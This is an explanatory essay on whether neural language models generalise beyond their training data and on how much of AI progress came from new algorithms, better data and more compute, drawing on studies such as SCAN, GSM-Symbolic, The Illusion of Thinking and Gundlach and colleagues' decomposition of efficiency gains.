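If a model retrieved its answers, the documents that contained those answers should have influenced it most. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Measuring a document's influence exactly requires retraining the model without it, which would take far too much computation for millions of documents. The researchers instead used an approximation that, like Domingos's formula, compares gradients, to estimate how much each document raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer.

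For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions, such as "What is the tallest mountain in the world?", and 40 mathematical questions involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a simple equation. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer.

| Questions with the answer among the top 500 documents | Smaller model | Larger model |
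|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For mathematics, the influential documents tended to show how to do the calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included a method for finding a slope, in code or equations. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question usually influenced the answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. Answers to factual questions mostly depended on a different set of documents for each question.

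Ruis and colleagues searched the sample to see whether it contained the sums. They found the answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that ranked outside the top 500. They found a complete answer for only one question, so the comparison with factual questions is not entirely even. The sample was also a small part of the training data, and rarer documents outside it could have mattered more. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, but describe their results as evidence, not proof.

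The study is strong evidence against simple retrieval for these questions. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that models use only known steps, because the documents contained those steps. It also covered only the kinds of problem that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

### Is every new case extrapolation?

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that networks almost always extrapolate, by a standard definition of the term. They were answering the common criticism that networks can only interpolate between their training examples.

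The definition treats each example as a point, with one dimension for each number that describes it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull of the training examples, and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

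For points scattered evenly through a ball with d dimensions, a theorem from 1988 gives the number of examples N at which a new point becomes likely to fall inside the hull when d is large:

N > 2^(d/2) / d

With 100 dimensions, this is 2⁵⁰ ÷ 100, or about 1.1 × 10¹³ examples. Each small colour picture in the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers, and with that many dimensions the formula gives a 459-digit number. Real pictures are not scattered evenly, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested standard image collections. Even when they kept only 30 of the 512 numbers in a trained image recogniser's internal representation of each picture, at most 14% of the test pictures fell inside the hull, and none did for CIFAR.

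The result refutes the critics' claim if extrapolation means falling outside the hull, but the hull is a poor test of what they mean. The four-digit binary numbers in Marcus's copying experiment are corners of a four-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube lies inside the hull of the others. Both 1100 and 1111 therefore count as extrapolation, although only 1111 lay outside what Marcus called the training space, which was the difference that affected the network's performance. The hull also includes cases it should exclude, such as a half-and-half blend of a cat picture and a lorry picture, even if the blend looks little like anything in the collection.

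Others had already noticed the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that in high dimensions, even test cases from the same source as the training examples require extrapolation in this sense. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing the hull "ultimately useless" once there are more dimensions than examples. If nearly every new case falls outside the hull, that fact can't predict which cases a network will get wrong. Balestriero and colleagues accept this and ask for a geometric definition that does track performance. Distance from the hull might work better, since *Over-parameterization* (2022) finds that test pictures all lie outside it, but only to a limited extent.

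### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task after training. Given the prompt "chat: cat, chien: dog, cheval:", it will continue with "horse", although nobody has told it to translate. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights stay the same, so what it does with the examples depends on procedures it already has. If those procedures were fully general, a prompt could teach it any simple pattern.

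Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested this with numbers instead of words. Each training sequence listed inputs and outputs of one hidden function, such as 1 and 3, 2 and 6, 4 and 12, and the model had to predict the next output. In one experiment, each input was a set of 20 numbers. Half of the functions depended on all 20, and half on only two. Given 16 examples of a new function of either kind, the model predicted outputs about as well as a model trained only on that kind, so it could evidently recognise which kind the examples came from.

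The model did much worse outside those families. After training on straight lines and on waves, it could continue either, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a line and a wave added together in similar proportions. It also failed on waves much faster or slower than those in training. The failure on sums is particularly telling because the model had trained on both parts but could not combine them, which is the kind of problem Fodor and Pylyshyn described.

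The model had only 9.5 million weights, about 170,000 times fewer than DeepSeek-V4, and the experiment is weak evidence about what happens with more varied training. With only two families of function, two special-purpose methods are easier to learn than a general one, but the web contains a vast number of kinds of task. Yadlowsky and colleagues also tried a version with tokens, closer to a language model, but could not get its loss to fall much. They left open whether their result carries over to language.

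Sutskever himself has come to doubt how far networks generalise. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a classmate who did well after 100 hours. He said that a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data a model is trained on and knows far less, but knows it "much more deeply".

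## How much progress came from new algorithms, from data and from computing power

The networks of 2026 can do far more than the ones Somers wrote about in 2017. If that improvement came mainly from running old methods on bigger computers, it supports the view that the field has had few new ideas since the early 1990s, but that view is hard to maintain if new methods were the main cause. Several researchers have tried to measure how much algorithms, data and compute each contributed.

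### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare these contributions in a common unit, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. They count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that go into training. Suppose an old method takes 10¹⁸ FLOPs to bring a model's loss down to 3, and a new method takes 2 × 10¹⁷. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, which means the old method could reach the same loss with five times as much compute.

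This unit does not capture some kinds of progress. A program that keeps the chips busier shortens training without reducing the number of operations, and a change that stops large training runs from failing may save no operations on runs that would have succeeded without it. The gain can also depend on scale, because a method that saves half the compute on a small model may save nine-tenths on a large one.

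### Modern methods on a network from 1989

In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. Andrej Karpathy, then director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the network in 2022 to see how much 33 years of research could improve it. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop.

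The original pictures seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank pictures from a later collection. He also had to guess some settings that the 1989 paper describes unclearly. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test pictures, compared with 102 for the original. He then modernised the training step by step without making the network bigger.

| Training method | Training pictures | Mistakes out of 2,007 |
|---|---|---|
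| 1989 methods | 7,291 | 82 |
| Cross-entropy loss instead of squared error | 7,291 | 87 |
| The same, with the AdamW optimiser | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, with pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, with dropout and rectified linear units | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 methods | 50,000 | 54 |
| All the modern methods | 50,000 | 24 |

(Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.)

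Modern methods removed 50 of the 82 mistakes, and seven times more data removed 28. The most useful of the new methods, shifting the training pictures slightly, removed 29 mistakes. Karpathy points out that this acts like a larger dataset, so it was largely a way of making more data. The new methods also needed more computing power. The final version went through the pictures 80 times instead of 23, which in 1989 would have stretched the training from three days to nearly twelve.

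Karpathy tested every version on the same 2,007 pictures, so the gap between 32 mistakes and 24 may be partly luck. The network's small size is a bigger limitation. A miniature transformer for images could not match the 1989 design, and Karpathy thought that residual connections and normalisation become relevant only in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller could have removed about 60% of the errors in 1989 but would have needed a bigger computer to reduce them further.

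### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

Researchers can study language models over a much wider range of sizes, because developers have published test results for many years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard sets of text and fitted a version of the scaling law in which methods also improve with time. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) converts this to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the period. By comparison, chips that double in performance every two years improve only 32-fold in a decade.

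The figure of 22,000 is very uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Epoch AI's summary of its study, shows 231 models that became both larger and better over the years, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from scale. The fitted formula has to separate the effect of scale from other sources of improvement statistically, using noisy data. An early version of the study put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, but the conference version widened the range to between 2 and 22 months. Over ten years, halving every 22 months would give a 44-fold gain, while halving every two months would give a gain of more than 10¹⁸. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the true gain might be about ten times smaller than the central estimate, because compute and measured efficiency tended to rise together in the published models.

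### Which inventions made the difference

Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is very poor and typically gives the right token a probability of about 0.5%.

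None of the components gave as much as a factor of two. Normalising before each layer's main calculation instead of after it gave a factor of 1.87, and using AdamW instead of ordinary gradient descent gave 1.67. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44, and changes to the learning-rate schedule gave almost no gain.

The components also saved less compute together than their separate results predicted. Multiplying the results for four of them gives a factor of 3.55, but a transformer with older versions of all four needed only 1.33 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in the Model T. Replacing one component at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed.

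Even after they included the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and borrowed other researchers' estimates for mixtures of experts, tokenisers and better data, they could account for a factor of only about 76. That left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They found most of it by training LSTMs and transformers of different sizes. Both designs have a loss floor of about 1.9, which no amount of compute can lower. Ten times more compute cut the loss above that floor by 19% for the transformer and 14% for the LSTM. According to the fitted curves, halving the loss above the floor takes about 1,700 times more compute with a transformer and about 31,000 times more with an LSTM, so each halving multiplies the transformer's compute advantage by about 18.

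In their experiments, the advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29 as the loss above the floor fell from 3.4 to 2.5. Extending the curves gave a factor of 77 at 2017 compute levels. At the 2023 level, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, it gave 352, even for a transformer that kept its older components and followed Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing compute between weights and data. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplied the advantage by another 3.7, and everything else they counted, including the mixture of experts, multiplied it by another 2.6.

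Because these gains multiply, we calculate the transformer's share using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The base-10 logarithm of the transformer's 352-fold gain is 2.55, which is 72% of 3.53, the logarithm of the total 3,360-fold gain.

| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better division between weights and data | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
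| Everything else counted | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer and the better division together make up 88%. The remaining 12% is a factor of 2.6, which still cuts the cost of a large training run by more than half.

The same arithmetic allows a rough comparison with compute, which grew about ten-million-fold in the period Ho and colleagues studied. The logarithm of ten million is 7, compared with 4.3 for a 22,000-fold algorithmic gain and 3.5 for a 3,360-fold gain. On this scale, compute contributed 60% to 70% of the progress. Ho and colleagues also concluded that compute contributed more than algorithms.

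### A long way from the experiments

The figure of 3,360 depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and its training took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The 2023 level of training compute is about 65,000 times higher. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, whereas companies train their models on many thousands of chips.

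Small errors in the slopes of the curves therefore greatly change the estimated total gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction. When they held the curves to the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the slope alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule made up most of the gain in every case, so the estimate of their share, 88%, is more robust than the estimate of the total gain, 3,360.

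The measured gap between transformers and LSTMs could also be too large or too small. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune large transformers and much less time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. But counting operations doesn't account for the transformer's ability to use many chips at once, so it could understate the transformer's advantage.

The experiments also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained between the 3,360 they account for and the original estimate of 22,000. The gap could come from the extrapolation, errors in that estimate, many small inventions that nobody has tested, or better training data.

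### Better text from the same web

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on text from one source, so they could not measure the effect of better data. In September 2026 Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Sutskever, and Han published an experiment that varied the data as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of recipe and text.

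The recipes start with OpenAI's GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2, an open model from the American institute Ai2. The earliest dataset contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The latest, UltraFineWeb, comes from much larger copies of the web, filtered by a program trained to recognise useful text.

A model's loss depends on the text it is predicting, so it isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets. Patel and Han instead used ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. With a training budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and six years of better recipes gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain and recipes for about one-third.

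Multiplying the two gains gives a total improvement of about 44 times, but when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, they measured an improvement of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times in total. Each kind of improvement seems to help a model less if it already has the other.

Oddly, The Pile, a collection that includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text it was meant to improve on. Patel and Han think this is because the questions suit models trained on ordinary web prose. A programming test might well reverse the order, so the gain of 12.0 depends as much on this set of questions as on the data. They also tuned few training settings apart from the learning rate, and say that the uncertainty in the figure for recipes is larger than their error bars.

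These results don't contradict the 72% share for the transformer, because all seven recipes use transformers and the comparison therefore excludes the largest improvement. The scale also differs. Small models have less capacity to spare for useless text than large ones, so Patel and Han suspect that better data matters less in large models. Some evidence supports this. According to Gundlach and colleagues, one large comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOPs found most older web collections within a factor of three of one another, but the makers of a newer collection claimed a tenfold gain.

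Patel and Han also argue that saving compute was not the main achievement of the newer recipes. As models grow, gradients explode, memory runs out and training becomes too slow, and much of the research went into preventing these failures. The value of that work is hard to detect in experiments with small models.

Most of the data collections in the experiment are selections from the same public copy of the web, Common Crawl, so the gain of 12.0 from data doesn't clearly support Morris, who attributed progress to new sources of data. Engineers got better at choosing from the same source, and a trained filter is itself a technique. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts algorithms and data together as "software", which is sensible because the boundary between them is so unclear.

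### Seventy-seven records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows improvements to be examined one by one. Contestants compete to train a language model with 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on web text in the shortest time, using eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

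METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a note in April 2026 that sorts the records by where each idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | FlashAttention 3, a faster program for computing attention | 6.7 |
| Adapted, with significant changes | A pattern of skip connections from the U-net design | 3.0 |
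| Invented in the contest | The Muon optimiser | 1.6 |

Imported ideas gave a little over half of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. METR classes ideas as imported or invented by whether they arose inside the contest, regardless of their age. One record gained 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a software tool that had only just come out. METR counts it as imported because the contestant only had to switch to it. Invented ideas could also have old parts, such as a way of giving each layer information about pairs of tokens, which combined an idea from 2017 with another from DeepSeek.

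The starting point also favoured borrowed ideas, because the first contestants began with code that was behind published research and spent much of their time catching up. Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, compared with a third of the later records.

METR's author also judged how obvious each idea was. Shallow and moderate changes together gave about a 21-fold speed-up, and the deeper ones added a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from tinkering, although this comparison undervalues Muon, which large developers later adopted for models thousands of times bigger. Some progress requires no new idea. For example, one AI system that took part discovered that the compiled program had not been applying one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

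One person did the sorting, with help from an AI coding tool, and someone else might have categorized things differently. The record contains only successes, so it doesn't show how many new ideas contestants tried and dropped. Because the contest measures time, it rewards better use of the chips as well as better learning.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the same contest to estimate how much cheaper it has become to match GPT-2 since 2019. METR gives Gundlach's figure as about 75 times, and puts the gain in FLOPs alone at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Patel and Han measured 1.57 times a year with a different test. Both rates are well below the 2.8 times a year implied by the 22,000-fold estimate, as we would expect if the biggest inventions save more compute on larger models.

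### Pretraining loss since early 2026

The experiments with small models can't show what has happened inside the leading companies since 2023. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, November 2026), reports the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was kept out of training.

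OpenAI calls the measure log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These values mean that the typical probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

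*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026, with Tom Cunningham) fits two straight lines to the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. If compute grows at a steady rate, an ordinary scaling law predicts that the decline will slow, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a fixed share of a shrinking remainder. Either OpenAI's compute grew much faster than before, its methods or data improved, or several of these happened together.

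The record isn't detailed enough to separate these causes, because OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against FLOPs, which would allow an estimate of a compute-equivalent gain.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an unexciting explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and then solved the problem in early 2026. Two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute reached its models at about the same time. The author presents this as the hypothesis that others must beat, and does not claim to know it is true. It fits the shape of the record, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The later fall looks so steep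 partly because the earlier line is so flat.

Part of the shape could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a switch to them can hide an improvement unless OpenAI corrected for it. OpenAI also concedes the sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

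Pretraining loss also leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes this point while publishing a similar falling curve for Anthropic. The omission is serious for 2023 to 2025 because, in Mowshowitz's reading, OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move helped about as much as using ten times the pretraining compute.

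Broader measures of ability do not show the same sudden change either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, while most useful work takes thousands of tokens.

The record is therefore good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI could still improve as of late 2026. It also shows that flat stretches can mislead, since anybody who saw the figures at the end of 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining was finished, yet the steepest fall on the chart came within months. But the record contains almost no information about the contribution of new ideas, because old methods with more compute could produce the same curve.

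### What the measurements imply about old ideas

If the figure of 3,360 is roughly right, an LSTM would have needed thousands of times more compute to match the language models of 2023. Chips that double in performance every two years take about 23 years to improve that much. The claim that researchers in the early 1990s lacked only computers and data is therefore too strong, even if we assume they already had the LSTM, which came out in 1997.

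Most of the gains, though, came from one design from 2017. The later improvements to pretraining that Gundlach and colleagues counted, up to 2023, came to a factor of about ten. Morris's claim that research mostly made existing models cheaper fits the years from 2017 to 2023 much better than it fits the whole period since 1993. It may fit the years after 2023 less well, because these measurements miss most of what reinforcement learning added, as well as the techniques that made it possible to train very large models.

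Dividing the credit between the transformer and compute is harder than the percentages suggest. The same design gave a 7.9-fold gain in small experiments and an estimated 352-fold gain at the scale of 2023, so much of what we record as algorithmic progress came from running one invention on bigger machines. If we extend the fitted curves to smaller scales, the advantage disappears at about 10¹³ FLOPs, more than a hundred times the compute that LeCun's digit reader used. This extrapolation is even more speculative than the upward one, but it suggests that a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1989 might have found it no better than its rivals and given it up.

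The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the older architecture chosen as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large modern transformers, each with a mixture of experts. Compared with LSTMs, which date from 1997, the efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year. Compared with transformers without a mixture of experts, which date from 2017, it stays about twice as high.

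## What happens when test problems differ from the training data

Loss and compute-equivalent gain measure how well a model handles text and questions much like those it trained on. To test it on unfamiliar problems, researchers change a problem so that the rule for solving it still works but a remembered pattern doesn't. The drop in score estimates how much of the original score came from memory.

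The estimate is misleading if the changed problems are also harder in some other way. Even somebody who knows the rule can make mistakes when the numbers are larger, the answers are longer or the question is ambiguous. Much of the argument over these tests is about whether the changes added this kind of difficulty.

### Familiar words in new commands

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought into a test called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands, and a network must translate each one into a sequence of actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained LSTMs and similar networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

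| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the list | 99.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks had learned that "jump" alone means JUMP and had practised "walk twice" and "run twice", but they almost never got "jump twice" right. "Turn left" was easier because the same action occurred in other training commands, such as "walk left", which starts with a left turn.

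The failure resembles that of Marcus's copying network. "Jump" appeared only by itself in training, so the examples were consistent with its being a word that never combines with others, like "hello". The networks lacked the assumption that a new verb behaves like other verbs.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 examples from an invented language, in which "dax" meant a red circle and "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Zup" appeared only by itself, meaning a yellow circle, so "zup fep" had to mean three yellow circles. People got about 81% of the new phrases right.

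Lake and Baroni then trained a small, ordinary transformer on 100,000 exercises, each with a different made-up grammar. Word meanings changed from one exercise to the next, so the network had to work them out from the examples in each exercise instead of memorising them. It got about 82% right on the test given to people. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, but Lake and Baroni had put human-like mistakes into its training answers. After similar training with scrambled versions of SCAN, it got fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands wrong.

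A standard transformer with no built-in symbols acquired the ability that critics had said such networks lacked, which supports much of the case made by defenders of neural networks. But it was trained specifically for that ability, and it still failed on SCAN when the correct answer was longer than any in training. Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that a network could be systematic but denied that it had to be, and the experiments of 2018 and 2023 support them on both points.

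Large language models overcame even the length problem. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google showed a GPT-3 model how to break a command into shorter ones and translate those first. With 14 examples in the prompt, the model got 99.7% of SCAN's long commands right, compared with 16% when given ordinary worked examples. The model evidently had the ability but didn't use it unless the prompt laid out the method. SCAN had been on the web for years by then, so it's a weak test of today's models.

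### School mathematics with the details changed

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that developers long used to measure mathematical reasoning. In one problem, a babysitter has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The solver must work out how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 14.

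For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and made 50 versions of each. They also made versions with two extra steps, and others with a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem with such a clause, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

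| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in the problems made practically no difference to GPT-4o's score, which would have fallen sharply if the model had been recalling answers. Small models' scores dropped more. But in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, Desi Ivanova and colleagues (2025) argued that many of the drops were small enough to be due to chance, and that the new versions tended to use larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder.

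Irrelevant clauses are a more serious problem. Adding them lowered the accuracy of even o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by nearly 19 percentage points. Showing models eight worked versions of the same problem without the clause hardly helped. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data.

However, children make a similar mistake. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them calculated an age from the numbers. Nearly every number in a school problem matters, and a pupil who has noticed this will try to use them all. The habit is a kind of pattern matching, but it doesn't show that the pupil can't add. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give their problems to people, so we don't know how much human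 scores would have dropped.

The newest model in the published comparison is o1-preview. Models of 2026 are far better at mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. A model that can do this probably doesn't need familiar numbers to answer a question about toys. But a proof doesn't test whether the model can ignore a misleading detail, so it doesn't address the most damaging of the Apple results.

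### Puzzles that grow

A problem can also be unfamiliar because it is bigger, even if the rule stays the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of discs, but *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five need 31 and ten need 1,023.

In June 2025 another Apple team, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, to test reasoning models. These models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, write out intermediate steps before answering. They did well on small and medium puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, Claude's accuracy fell sharply at around eight discs. As the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed,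 the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt didn't prevent the collapse.

Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. He pointed out that the models had limited output length and sometimes wrote that they were stopping to save space. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they wrote a correct one. He also noticed that some of the river-crossing puzzles, in which a boat has to carry pairs of people across under certain restrictions, are impossible to solve. This is the case with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, but the scoring still counted the models' failures on these puzzles as wrong answers.

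The second objection is right, but the first explains only part of the collapse. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 discs need about 330,000 tokens, far more than Claude's limit of 64,000, but eight discs need only about 2,600. Accumulated small errors better explain failures at that size. A model that makes each move correctly 99% of the time will complete all 255 moves for eight discs only about 8% of the time, and will almost never complete the 1,023 moves for ten. Even someone who understands the puzzle perfectly could fail this way, by not applying the rule reliably.

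Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. With the impossible river crossings removed, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs even when they had to produce only a few moves at a time, so the output limit does not fully explain their failures.

These objections do not explain one of Shojaee's results. Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11. Neither length nor accumulated error accounts for this. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few worked examples of river crossings of that size, which would mean that familiarity mattered more than difficulty.

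Later work removed the collapse by changing the system around the model. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They gave each move to a fresh copy of a small language model and had several copies vote on it. They also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that reliable execution is possible but not that the model could have found the method itself.

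### Models with known training data

A weakness of all these tests of large models is that outsiders can't check what was in the training data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on data they made themselves. Chain of thought means the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

In one experiment, models learned to transform short strings of letters. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so ABCD becomes NOPQ. Another rearranges the letters, so ABCD might become BCDA. Each problem applied two operations in sequence, and the model had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer. Accuracy was 100% on combinations the model had practised, but 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed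 with strings of three or five.

Some outputs had sensible-looking steps but a wrong answer. Others reached the right answer through the wrong steps, which can happen because these two operations give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a chain of thought reproduces patterns from training and can look like reasoning when it is not.

The 0.01% is a striking failure, much the same as SCAN's "jump". Some of the study's other tests were unfair because they used operations that had never appeared in training, which no learner could have understood. The training was also as narrow as in Yadlowsky's experiment with lines and waves, so learning each combination separately was the easiest solution. Lake and Baroni had made that solution useless by training their model on 100,000 grammars. Zhao and colleagues found that a very small amount of training on a new combination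 fixed the failure, so their models had learned something reusable about the parts.

Larger models show a milder version of the same dependence. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), the linguist Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in the 13-place cipher. The model decoded 51% correctly when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the rule was the same. In a 2024 follow-up, o1-preview was far more accurate but still did better on likely sentences.

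### ARC-AGI

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can retrain their models on known data. The alternative is to keep the test problems secret and make every one different, as Chollet did with his coloured-grid puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. The rule to be found turns the first grid of each example pair into the second, and the solver then applies it to a new grid. Here is a very simple task of this kind, with numbers for colours, 0 for an empty square, and slashes between the rows:

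| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example | 3 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 / 0 3 0 / 0 0 3 |
| Example | 0 0 5 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 5 / 0 5 0 / 5 0 0 |
| Test | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 7 0 0 | ? |

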